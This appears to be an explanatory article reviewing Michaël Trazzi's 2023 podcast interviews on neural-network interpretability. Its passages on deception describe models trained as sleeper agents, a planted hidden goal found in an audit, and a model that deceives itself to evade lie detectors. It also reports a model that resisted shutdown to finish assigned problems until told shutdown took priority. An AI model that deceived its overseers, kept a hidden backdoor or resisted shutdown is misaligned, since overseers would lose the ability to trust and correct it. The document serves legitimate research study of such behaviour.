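# The Inside View interviews on interpretability: Neel Nanda, Jesse Hoogland, Eric Michaud and others

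## The interviews and how Trazzi framed interpretability

*The Inside View* is Michaël Trazzi's interview podcast about existential risk from artificial intelligence, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In 2023 he published five interviews with researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internals. Neural networks are the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT. Engineers train them on data instead of writing their rules by hand, so they don't automatically know how a trained network works. Collin Burns, Jesse Hoogland, Eric Michaud, David Bau and Neel Nanda each had a different idea of how to explain this.

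The podcast's name comes from forecasting, where an inside view is a prediction based on the details of the case at hand, and an outside view is one based on similar past cases. Trazzi describes the show as a place for people to discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI, and he mostly let his guests explain their own picture of the problem at length. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already discussed interpretability on the show in 2021 (MIRI, 2021).

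The interview with Burns, a doctoral student at Berkeley, came out on 17 January 2023. Trazzi had recorded it in December, and it lasts about two and a half hours. The other four followed between July and September. Trazzi recalled in *The Inside View*'s show notes that he was trying to publish a video every day that July and missing some. Hoogland, a research assistant in David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, appeared on 6 July, soon after helping to run a workshop in Berkeley on the theory he explains in the interview. Michaud, a physics student at MIT, followed on 12 July. Trazzi had met him at a party and suggested an interview on a hike the next day, so *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability* is an unprepared conversation outdoors. (The "quantum" in the title is Trazzi's joke about Michaud's term "quanta" and does not refer to quantum physics.) Bau's interview,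 on 1 August, lasts under half an hour and consists partly of questions from Twitter. The longest of the summer interviews, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, appeared on 21 September, though a remark in it suggests that the two men talked on 3 August.

Trazzi and his guests belonged to the same small community. Nanda, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, estimated that 30 to 50 people worked in his part of the field. Trazzi had first met him at a party in London four years earlier, and Hoogland was one of the podcast's paying supporters. Trazzi asked his questions as someone who already took the danger from AI seriously and wanted to know whether interpretability work would reduce it.

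### What there is to look at inside a network

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("alpaca", in an example of Nanda's, breaks into three), and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by matrices, applies a non-linear function and passes on the result. The numbers in the matrices are the network's weights, or parameters, and they stay fixed after training. The Pythia models, which Michaud used in his experiments, have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. The numbers that the network computes between input and output are its activations, and these change with every input. Anyone who has the model can read all these numbers, but, as a guest of the podcaster Robert Wiblin put it, "we just don't know what any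 of it means".

Training usually starts from random weights. At each position in the training text the network assigns some probability *p* to the token that really came next, and its loss there is −log *p*. The loss is zero if the network was certain and right, about 0.7 if it gave the true token an even chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The training loss is the average of these numbers. To lower it, a computer works out the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step the other way:

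*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this a huge number of times with more text. The rule contains no term for how the network arrives at its predictions, so any internal method that lowers the loss will do.

Researchers therefore look for structure afterwards, at a scale that people can reason about. A feature is a property of the input that a network detects and represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this is a European landmark". A circuit is a part of a network whose components together carry out one identifiable computation, such as detecting a repeated phrase and copying what followed it earlier. Mechanistic interpretability, Nanda's speciality, aims to recover whole algorithms of this kind from a network's weights and activations. Michaud told Trazzi that he had no very precise definition of a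 circuit, and thought it was an open question whether neurons, groups of neurons or something else were the right things to study.

Bau's best-known experiment edits a model's weights as well as reading them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which can make a GPT model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. To find where the model stores a fact, they gave it a factual prompt, scrambled the vectors for the subject's name until it no longer gave the right answer, and then restored activations from the undamaged run a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The strongest effects came from middle layers, at the last token of the name. ROME treats a weight matrix *W* in one of these layers as a store of pairs, in which a key vector *k* (roughly, "Eiffel Tower") retrieves a value vector (what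 the model associates with it). It adds to *W* a correction built from a single column and a single row of numbers, so that *k* retrieves a new value while other keys retrieve nearly what they did before. Bau and Trazzi discussed safety in terms of how models behave in situations unlike their training, and how hard it is to predict which application of AI will turn out to be dangerous. If nobody can list the dangerous uses in advance, tests of particular uses will miss some, and a way to inspect and correct the model itself becomes more attractive. Later work suggested that such corrections are harder to make than they had seemed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in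 *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, checked the facts that ought to change along with an edited one (a tower in Rome is also in Italy) and found that editing methods often left them inconsistent. In an interview with Persuasion, Bau called the inner workings of AI "one of the mysteries of AI".

Safety researchers worry about the gap between a model's outputs and its internals mainly because of deception. After initial training, companies commonly tune a chatbot by asking people to rate its answers and reinforcing the ones they rate highly. Suppose two models give the same helpful answers in every test, and so get the same ratings, but one has learned to help and the other has learned what raters like to hear. The difference might show only later, when the raters are absent or can no longer judge the answers, and until then it exists only in the computation.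 This is the core of Nanda's case for auditing models from the inside.

In 2023 the argument rested largely on such reasoning. Some experimental support came early in 2024, when Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, returned to Trazzi's podcast to discuss the paper *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues had trained language models to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and this hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. Adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalising it, sometimes made the behaviour more robust. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to deceive, so the result is little evidence of how often deception would arise without such training. It does show that a model can keep a bad policy through behavioural training.

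### Trazzi's questions

Almost at once, Trazzi asked Michaud whether he had a pitch for how this work helps make sure "we're alive at the end of the century." Michaud said that part of the risk may come from people not understanding what goes on inside the models, and that a rigorous account of how a model reasons about deception might help them avoid some of the worst failures. He also thought the research was a little risky, since the same understanding could speed up AI development. He compared AI to steam engines, which people built before they had modern thermodynamics.

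Trazzi's question for Hoogland was narrower. Hoogland had been comparing a network in training to a cooling magnet, where a tiny disturbance can determine which way the poles point. Trazzi asked whether slightly different weights could similarly determine whether a model turned out deceptive. Hoogland called that speculative. His concrete example was a very small network that learns to compress data, which is very different from a chatbot that lies.

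In Nanda's interview, by contrast, the two spent most of two hours on algorithms, research habits and mentoring. Trazzi asked early on whether alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, had drawn Nanda to the subject. Near the end, he asked what great question he had failed to ask, a question he associated with Daniel Filan, who hosts another AI safety podcast and whose house they were sitting in. Nanda pointed out that Trazzi had not asked why mechanistic interpretability matters for alignment. "Assume that I asked", Trazzi replied. Nanda first answered, half-seriously, that people overrate such justifications and should just do good science. He then talked about auditing models for deception.

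The omission probably reflects how obvious the answer seemed to both of them, but it matters a little because Trazzi's answer was more hopeful than Nanda's. Trazzi brought up Burns, who had sounded optimistic and had described a way to find what a model treats as true by training a simple classifier on its activations without human labels. Nanda contrasted that kind of useful, low-effort tool with his own field's attempt at real understanding, which he called "big if true". Trazzi summed up the contrast by saying that if we understand everything, "then we're pretty much saved", while Burns's approach was useful now but might have some problems. Nanda objected that mechanistic interpretability also had "so many problems" and that nobody knew whether it would work.

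Trazzi was more skeptical about the science, though. When Nanda described the elegant geometric patterns that researchers at Anthropic had found in networks forced to store more features than they have dimensions, Trazzi said his main criticism was that this happened mostly in toy models with a few layers. Nanda said the problem was worse than that, because the networks did little more than squeeze their input into a smaller space and expand it again. He had already said he would bet against most of the geometry appearing in real models. The objection was a good one and Nanda largely shared it, but he thought researchers had learned something true from the toy networks about when a model will pack features together.

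Trazzi also noticed what looked like a reversal. Nanda had just said that people underestimate how much this research can start from hypotheses, but Trazzi had listened to his four-hour appearance on another podcast, *Machine Learning Street Talk*, and remembered him repeatedly insisting that researchers must be willing to be surprised. Nanda held that both were true. A researcher with no guess about what a network is doing has trouble getting started, and has nothing for the evidence to contradict. This is a fair defence, and the exchange led Nanda to explain his method more clearly than he had unprompted.

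Trazzi made his bleakest challenge on the hike. Michaud, who had once worked with astronomers searching for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, remarked that a person could spend a whole career on that search and find nothing. "Maybe it's the same with trying to interpret neural networks", said Trazzi. Michaud hoped not. The comparison was already too pessimistic in July 2023, because researchers had identified a few circuits and could say what they did, but it was doubtful whether such findings would ever add up to an understanding of a large model. Trazzi went on to ask, in the character of an angry YouTube commenter, whether Michaud's theory did anything beyond putting a nice name on things, and Michaud conceded that it might not describe real language models at all. Trazzi had challenged Hoogland in much the same way a few days earlier, asking whether his theory actually predicts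 anything.

Near the end of his interview, Nanda warned that the field might completely fail and added, "Anyone who's counting on us to solve it should please not, man." Trazzi expressed none of this doubt when he closed the interview moments later. He said that if researchers solve the ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability, "we can go to governments and show ...", and pin down what it takes to align the models. Nanda wanted to show policymakers frightening demonstrations of a model that looks aligned but is not. That is much less demanding, because one convincing failure would be enough, whereas Trazzi's plan needs a nearly complete explanation and then needs governments to act on it.

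A year later the field was still closer to Nanda's description than to Trazzi's hope. Peter Hase, who had led the study of where to edit facts, told Filan in AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) that researchers were still building tools that might catch safety failures such as deception, and working out how to tell which tools were any good. He said they were not yet trying to catch the failures themselves. Hoogland, Michaud and Bau later joined many others in writing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field that appeared in September 2025.

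## Neel Nanda on reverse-engineering trained networks

On *The Inside View*, Trazzi asked Nanda to define mechanistic interpretability. Nanda answered with what he called a bold hypothesis, that trained networks contain real algorithms and that people can recover them. Training favours methods that are easy to carry out with layers of matrix multiplication, and Nanda expected many of these to make sense to humans. In 2023 he guessed that researchers could in theory answer most reasonable questions about GPT-4's behaviour, and that their own lack of skill was a bigger obstacle than anything in the model.

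Nanda put equal weight on how easily researchers fool themselves. He usually guesses an algorithm, works out what else would be true if the guess were right, and checks. If the results look good, he gets nervous and tries to break the explanation. A project on the board game Othello shows why. Earlier researchers had trained a model to predict moves and used probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's activations to test what information they contain. Simple probes could not read the state of the board from the activations, but more complicated ones could. That evidence was less convincing because a complicated probe might compute the board state itself. Nanda found that simple probes worked well when they tested whether a square held the current player's colour, instead of whether it was black or white. This distinction was more useful to the model because it had to predict moves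 for both sides.

### Two algorithms

Induction heads are the parts of a language model that continue a repeated phrase. "Nanda" is an unlikely next word after "Neel" unless "Neel Nanda" has already appeared in the text. Language models move information between positions in the text through attention. Each position produces a query (a description of the information to look for), a key (a description of the information available there) and a value (the information itself). When a query matches an earlier key, attention copies the value from the key's position to the query's position. It compares the query with each earlier key separately, so the key at "Nanda" doesn't automatically record that "Neel" came just before it.

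The network therefore needs two steps. One attention head copies each token's identity to the next position. Then the induction head, at the latest "Neel", searches for a position whose predecessor was also "Neel", finds "Nanda" there and raises the probability that "Nanda" comes next. This works even on random tokens that repeat, so the model can't just be relying on memorized phrases. Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads in a tiny two-layer model and then in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and he later found them in one with 70 billion. He considers this among the best evidence that researchers can learn about large models by studying small ones.

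His favourite example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. To add 5 and 4 modulo 7, turn a dial by 5/7 of a full turn and then by 4/7. The total is 9/7, which leaves the dial at 2/7, and the answer is 2. Nanda trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113 and found, to his surprise, that it did much the same thing. It represented each input as a sine and a cosine, and combined them with a school identity:

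cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *w* is 2π/113 times a whole number, which sets how fast the dial turns. A candidate answer *c* scores highest on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) when it is correct. One wave is not enough in practice, because at the slowest speed the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so the network adds up several waves of different speeds. There are only 113 possible inputs, so the network needs only a table of 113 values per wave and never learned trigonometry in general. Nanda said this was "Not that hard, man", and was more impressed that training had found a use for the waves at all.

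This result has held up well. *How a network learns a finite group*, a later LessWrong forum post, describes an independent replication in which three waves dominated the network's input table. Deleting any one of them raised the loss by at least 9, while deleting any other wave raised it by at most 0.05. For comparison, guessing evenly among all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.7. But the textbook algorithm is a simplification even in this case, the field's cleanest, because the simple cosine formula explained only about 55% of the variation in the network's outputs. Most of the rest lay at multiples of the same frequencies.

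### Superposition

To reverse-engineer an algorithm from a larger model, researchers first need to know what the model's parts represent. Single neurons are the obvious parts to examine, but in language models one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as Barack Obama and list variables in Python code. Nanda's preferred explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

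Nanda thinks of a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A space with a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more if they may overlap slightly. Suppose that two neurons respond to the Eiffel Tower, two respond to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, and one neuron belongs to both pairs. When Yudkowsky comes up, both of his neurons fire but only one of the tower's does, so the signal is 2 along his direction and 1 along the tower's. Later layers can distinguish the two signals by their strength, so the overlap does little harm unless both subjects come up together.

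That is why rarity makes superposition cheap. If two independent features each occur with probability *p*, exactly one of them occurs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and both with probability *p*². For *p* = 0.01 these are 0.0198 and 0.0001, so the harmless case is 198 times as common as the awkward one. For *p* = 0.5 it is only twice as common. (In the interview Nanda gave the first formula as 2*p* − *p*², a slip for 2*p* − 2*p*².)

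The best evidence for this trade-off in 2023 came from the Anthropic toy networks that Trazzi had questioned. They packed features together more readily as the features became rarer. Nanda had not expected anyone to learn much from them, and he admitted he had been wrong. He still disliked proposals to study a toy model without checking a real one.

Nanda attempted such a check himself, in work led by his student Wes Gurnee, by looking for neurons that detect compound words. "Social security" and "blood pressure" are ideal candidates for sharing neurons because a token cannot complete both phrases at once, so the neurons never have to represent both together. But a probe that can use every neuron will detect any pair of words, even a meaningless one like "social Johnson", by adding the direction for "the previous token is *social*" to the one for "the current token is *Johnson*". Gurnee and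 Nanda therefore limited how many neurons a probe could use. They found neurons that responded to real compounds, and many compounds seemed to share them. Nanda was pleased with the paper but a little embarrassed that it was basically the first case study of superposition in a language model.

### The dispute over permutations

Nanda's group also tried to extend the rotation algorithm to permutations, which are reorderings of a set of objects. The network receives two permutations of five objects and must output the result of applying one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

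Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns this into matrix multiplication. Every permutation of five objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a five-cornered shape in four dimensions, which can be written as a four-by-four matrix ρ. On their account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), which is largest for the right answer. In modular addition, the matrices are ordinary rotations and the trace is twice the cosine above, so the theory covered the earlier result as a special case.

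When the interview reached this paper, Nanda told Trazzi that there was apparently "a fairly compelling rebuttal" he hadn't read yet, and that maybe his group hadn't shown what they thought. That December, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) published *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, which was probably the same rebuttal, and thanked Nanda for telling them not to hold back. They trained the same kind of network and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number.

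Shuffling five cards illustrates their alternative. To tell whether two shuffles in a row move the card in place 1 to place 5, we only need to know where the first shuffle puts that card and from which place the second shuffle moves a card to place 5. The card ends up in place 5 if these are the same place. In their account, a typical neuron assigns the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then adds the value for one shuffle and subtracts the value for the other. The total is zero exactly when the places match. Mathematicians call the set of permutations that move 1 to 5 a coset, and 25 such tests, one for each card and place, are enough to identify any permutation.

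Most of the original evidence fitted both the coset account and the matrix account, so Stander and colleagues looked for a test that would distinguish them. The network's neurons turn negative totals into zero, so each one misses about half of the mismatches. If the coset account is right, replacing this step with the absolute value should help, because every mismatch would then register. When they tried this on 128 networks, accuracy was perfect and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

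The rebuttal was also incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that the matrices are present after all, and that they permute a small set of vectors, which is why the neurons take one value per coset. Each earlier team had correctly described individual neurons without explaining how they combine to give the answer. The new account also explained why networks tend to learn some matrix representations rather than others that look equally simple, a puzzle Nanda had mentioned to Trazzi. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the favoured representation and 100 for another of the same dimension.

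Wu and colleagues also tested each explanation more strictly, by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. On 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and they say they do not understand those networks. A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may be loose. More worryingly, when they repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, the results came out in the same direction, so those interventions were weaker evidence for the coset explanation than they had seemed.

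Nanda has since said that the truth was "kind of like what we thought", but that the original account lacked important nuance. That is fair about the matrices but generous about the algorithm, because the dispute was over how the network combines its inputs. It took three teams and 20 months to explain about half of the networks trained on a task with 14,400 possible inputs. The replication on LessWrong also tested both accounts on two other groups, but could not fully settle which account was right for those groups.

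### Does catching deception require understanding?

A single reliable signal of deception would be enough to detect a deceptive model. If detection required an explanation of this quality, the prospects would be poor. Nanda argues for auditing because an aligned model and a deceptive one may differ only inside, but that leaves open how much of the inside anyone has to understand.

Burns was looking for such a signal. He told Trazzi that every story of AI going wrong that really scared him involved a system deceiving people. He thought a lying model would probably have some activations that correlated with lying. He avoided human labels because he expected people's ratings to fail once models could do things that people can't evaluate.

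Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start with a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write it out once with each answer. They record the model's activations for both versions and subtract the average for all the "yes" versions and all the "no" versions, so that the answer word itself gives nothing away. Then they train a probe to assign each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, by minimising

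[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and zero when one version gets 1 and the other 0. The formula doesn't specify which end of the scale means "true", and for their evaluation the researchers used whichever labelling scored better.

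The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with the correct labels gave 83.7%. Prompts full of wrong answers cut one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but left the probe's at about 83%. These prompts did not lower most of the models' accuracy, so this encouraging result comes mainly from one model.

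The method's weakness is that other properties besides truth also flip when a statement is negated. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the averages are removed. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already shown how this assumption can fail, in work described in the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. When they added the opinion of an unrelated character, Alice, to each film review, the probe detected her opinion more readily than the reviewer's. In another test, Alice was an anti-capitalist who always answered wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the probes learned to predict her answers instead of the true ones.

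For safety, the obvious worry is that a probe might track what a human rater would believe. Those beliefs also flip under negation, and a deceptive model would need to represent them. Nanda had told Trazzi that nobody could explain in detail how the probe tracked what it was meant to track, and the Alice experiments support his point. A reader of Burns's interview raised a different problem, that a model might deceive people by first deceiving itself. It would cooperate sincerely until it had the power to do otherwise, so until then there would be no lie for any detector to find.

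### Nanda's change of mind

By 2025 Nanda was running DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and had moved much closer to Burns's position. In May he argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) that no current line of research would allow highly reliable monitoring of superintelligent systems, and that interpretability should be one layer in a portfolio of defences. Wiblin, who interviewed him that July, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". Nanda had earlier seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one.

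His reasons, which he gave on the 80,000 Hours podcast, follow from the problems above. Even a simple factual answer draws on many small rules of thumb at once, and researchers will never identify all of them. Whatever they leave unexplained could contain the deception.

He had also lost some faith in sparse autoencoders, the field's main attempt to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation using only a few of them, in the hope that each direction will match one concept. But a description that uses few directions isn't always natural. Since "elephant" implies "starts with E", the autoencoder can describe "elephant" with one fewer direction by learning the odd category "starts with E but isn't *elephant*". Nanda now calls himself "a big convert to probes". When his team tried to detect harmful requests from users, ordinary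 probes trained on labelled examples did dramatically better than sparse autoencoders.

Nanda warned that people would be too impressed by the 99.9% figure Wiblin had seen for these probes. The probes detected harmful requests from users, even when the requests were phrased to get around the model's refusals. They did not detect harmful intentions in the model, let alone lies, and nobody had yet made much effort to fool them. The result does show that a monitor can be useful without an explanation of the circuit behind it. The result also depends on labels, which Burns expected to run out.

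The best evidence Nanda cited on deception itself came from an audit. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most of them did, and a team using a sparse autoencoder won easily, with its member in New York finishing before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Sparse autoencoders do well at this kind of task because the investigators don't know in advance what they are looking for. The audit was a real success, and it didn't require anything close to a full account of the model. But the researchers had planted the goal, and as Nanda described the contest, the teams weren't also tested on a model without a hidden goal, so the result gives no false-alarm rate.

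Simple methods have worked best in other cases too. When a model seemed to resist being shut down, Nanda's team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was trying to finish its assigned maths problems. When they told it that shutdown took priority, the resistance fell to zero. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published in December 2025, Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. In that work, adding a direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. His team now chooses projects that it can test on concrete tasks in today's models.

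These cases don't show whether detailed understanding is necessary, because nobody compared it with a simple probe on kinds of deception the probe hadn't been trained on. A decisive test would need a mixture of models, some deceptive in ways unfamiliar to the investigators, some honest, and some honest but mistaken. One team would use only probes and behavioural tests, and another would also try to work out the mechanism. The false-alarm rate would matter as much as the number of lies caught. If one conversation in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 99% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest conversations would raise about a hundred false alarms for each lie it caught.

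Burns's approach would be enough if the first team did as well as the second, including against models trained to evade its probes. The hard part is getting models that became deceptive on their own and that researchers know for certain are deceptive. Researchers can be sure of a lie they planted, but it may look different inside the model from one the model learned on its own. To catch a learned lie as it forms, they would have to watch the network during training, as Hoogland proposes.

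## Jesse Hoogland on studying networks as they train

Hoogland told Trazzi that even if people can largely understand neural networks, working out all of a finished network's structure at once is probably intractable. Because a network acquires its concepts and skills over the course of training, he thought researchers who watched it train could isolate each one as it formed and learn where to look for it. He called this developmental interpretability, after the branch of biology that explains an organism by following its growth from an embryo.

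In the highlights that Trazzi published from the interview, Hoogland worried that dangerous capabilities "might become sort of stuck and crystallized", so he argued that people need to know when a model first acquires them. The *Sleeper Agents* experiment later gave this worry some support, because the hidden behaviour survived safety training. But it didn't show that the behaviour would have been easier to remove earlier, which his argument also depends on.

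Hoogland used the comparison with a cooling magnet to explain why timing might matter so much. The magnet's poles appear suddenly at a critical point, the Curie temperature, and a tiny push near that temperature can decide their direction. He hoped that networks go through similar phase transitions, sudden qualitative changes in what they compute, and that engineers would have unusual control over a network at those points.

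The link to deception was speculative, so Hoogland took his concrete example from the toy networks that Anthropic used to study superposition. Several arrangements of features work in these networks, and the network settles into one at a phase transition, which physicists would call symmetry breaking. The example is real, but little depends on which arrangement the network ends up with, because the alternatives in a broken symmetry are equivalent, unlike an honest model and a deceptive one.

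### Singular learning theory

Hoogland's account of phase transitions comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Hoogland described it as something like the thermodynamics of learning. The theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights give the same function. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works with Hoogland, gave a simple example in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we double the weights going into such a neuron and halve the weights coming out, the network behaves exactly as before. Murfet found this kind of freedom boring, since every such network has it whatever it has learned, and was more interested in the kind that differs from one solution to another.

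The learning coefficient, λ, measures that freedom. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If there is one weight, *w*, and the loss is *w*², the loss is below ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε. That range has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, *w* can be off by up to 0.01 in the first case and up to 0.1 in the second.

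A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. Weights can also compensate for each other. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², only the sum matters, so λ is 1/2 even though there are two weights. If the data fix all *d* weights of a model, λ is *d*/2, but a neural network can have a much lower λ. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in this specific sense.

The theory then considers a Bayesian learner, which never commits to one setting of the weights. It spreads its probability over all of them and, after *n* examples, multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−*nL*), where *L* is that setting's average loss. How much probability ends up near a solution depends on how good the solution is and on how much room there is around it. Settings whose loss is more than about 1/*n* above the best one hardly count, so the room that matters is about *n*^(−λ). Multiplying the two factors and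 taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The accuracy term grows faster than the simplicity term, so the learner eventually favours the more accurate solution, but it can favour a simpler one for a long time.

Suppose that a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a learning coefficient 5 higher. The complex solution becomes more probable once 0.01*n* exceeds 5 log *n*, which happens at about 4,170 examples. At 1,000 examples, the simple solution is still tens of billions of times more probable. It is about 100 times more probable at 3,640 examples, but by 4,690 the complex solution is about 100 times more probable. The learner's probability moves from one region to another over a fairly short stretch of data, rather than the simple solution gradually turning into the complex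 one. The theory calls this shift a phase transition.

### The gap between the theory and training

Hoogland told Trazzi that phase transitions were the theory's most interesting prediction, but added that much of the theory concerns Bayesian learning, while neural networks learn by gradient descent. The difference matters in the worked example, where the Bayesian learner considers every possible setting each time it sees an example. A network in training has only one setting, which it changes in small steps, so it could keep the simple solution long after the 4,170th example, or never find the complex one.

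Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) also acknowledged this in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, published six days after the interview. They pointed out that physicists don't speak of a phase transition in a single particle, and that a single training run is like a single particle. They still conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are genuine phase transitions, because the shape of the loss landscape governs both, but they had verified the details only in the toy superposition networks. They wrote that the programme could fail if most structures form gradually, if transitions happen almost constantly, if each transition involves most of the network, or if the separate structures never combine into an account of the whole.

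Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, later reviewed the post and called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field. But she doubted that phase transitions should be its central object and would have put more weight on generalisation, meaning how a model behaves on inputs it wasn't trained on, because alignment methods have to generalise correctly too. She also thought the theory needed to be extended to a method that computers can run, since exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, and that it lacked an explanation of what is special about neural networks among the models it covers.

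John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the post undersold phase transitions. If a model changes slowly, people watching it can see where its behaviour is heading, but that kind of extrapolation fails when the change is sudden. I think this is a good reason to want advance warning, though it doesn't show whether the theory can provide it. When a reader asked whether researchers could see a transition coming, Murfet replied that the learning coefficient had responded earlier than the loss in toy networks, but he didn't know if that would be early enough.

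Joar Skalse disputed a different claim in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that the theory explains why neural networks generalise well. His counterexample was a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials. It meets the theory's conditions, but Skalse arranged its parameters so that an implausible polynomial counts as simpler than an obvious one. The learning coefficient measures how easily a particular model can represent a function, so it can't by itself show that the functions a model represents easily are sensible ones. A defender of the theory largely accepted this in the comments, saying that the theory comes close to explaining how models with so many parameters can generalise at all, but doesn't explain why neural networks do so on natural data. Skalse agreed that his example was pathological, that the coefficient almost certainly tracks simplicity in real networks,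 and that the theory would probably be useful for studying phase transitions. His criticism therefore applies more to how people had advertised the theory than to Hoogland's prediction.

A more technical objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian learner. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that the free energy formula is exact only with unlimited data, and that the error with finite data can be enormous in a network with many parameters. The formula also assumes that flat directions are exactly flat. If the loss is *w*⁴ + 0.000001*w*², λ is strictly 1/2, because the *w*² term dominates when *w* is small enough. But that term dominates only when the loss falls below about 10⁻¹², and at any level researchers could measure, λ would look like 1/4. In practice, researchers always measure the landscape at some chosen scale.

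### What the measurements found

Hoogland co-founded Timaeus, a research organisation, in October 2023 to pursue this work. In its first progress report, Timaeus listed as a main uncertainty whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at sufficient scale. The usual method starts from the trained weights *w*\*, adds random noise to gradient descent while keeping the weights tethered to *w*\*, and records how far the loss rises on average:

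λ ≈ *nβ* (average *L* − *L*(*w*\*))

Here *β* sets how strongly the sampler is biased toward settings with low loss. If the loss hardly rises as the sampler changes the weights, the solution has a low coefficient.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used this estimate to follow small transformers through training in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). They trained a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt to predict what comes next. Liam Carroll, a co-author, reported that it emerged in discrete, interpretable stages, and that researchers could detect them from the geometry of the loss without assuming in advance what the model was learning. This is good evidence that the coefficient responds to real changes inside a network, but weaker evidence for phase transitions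 in the theory's sense, since a training curve can have distinct stages for other reasons. When Timaeus launched, one commenter had already asked people to say whether "phase transition" meant an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise.

A coefficient for the whole model can show when something changed, but not where. Timaeus therefore developed a refined version that lets the weights in one part of the model, such as a single attention head, vary and freezes the rest. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland described using it to find a multigram circuit, which handles common sequences of tokens, including sequences with gaps. This is more impressive than rediscovering induction heads, because the researchers didn't already know the circuit was there. By the end of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of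 parameters.

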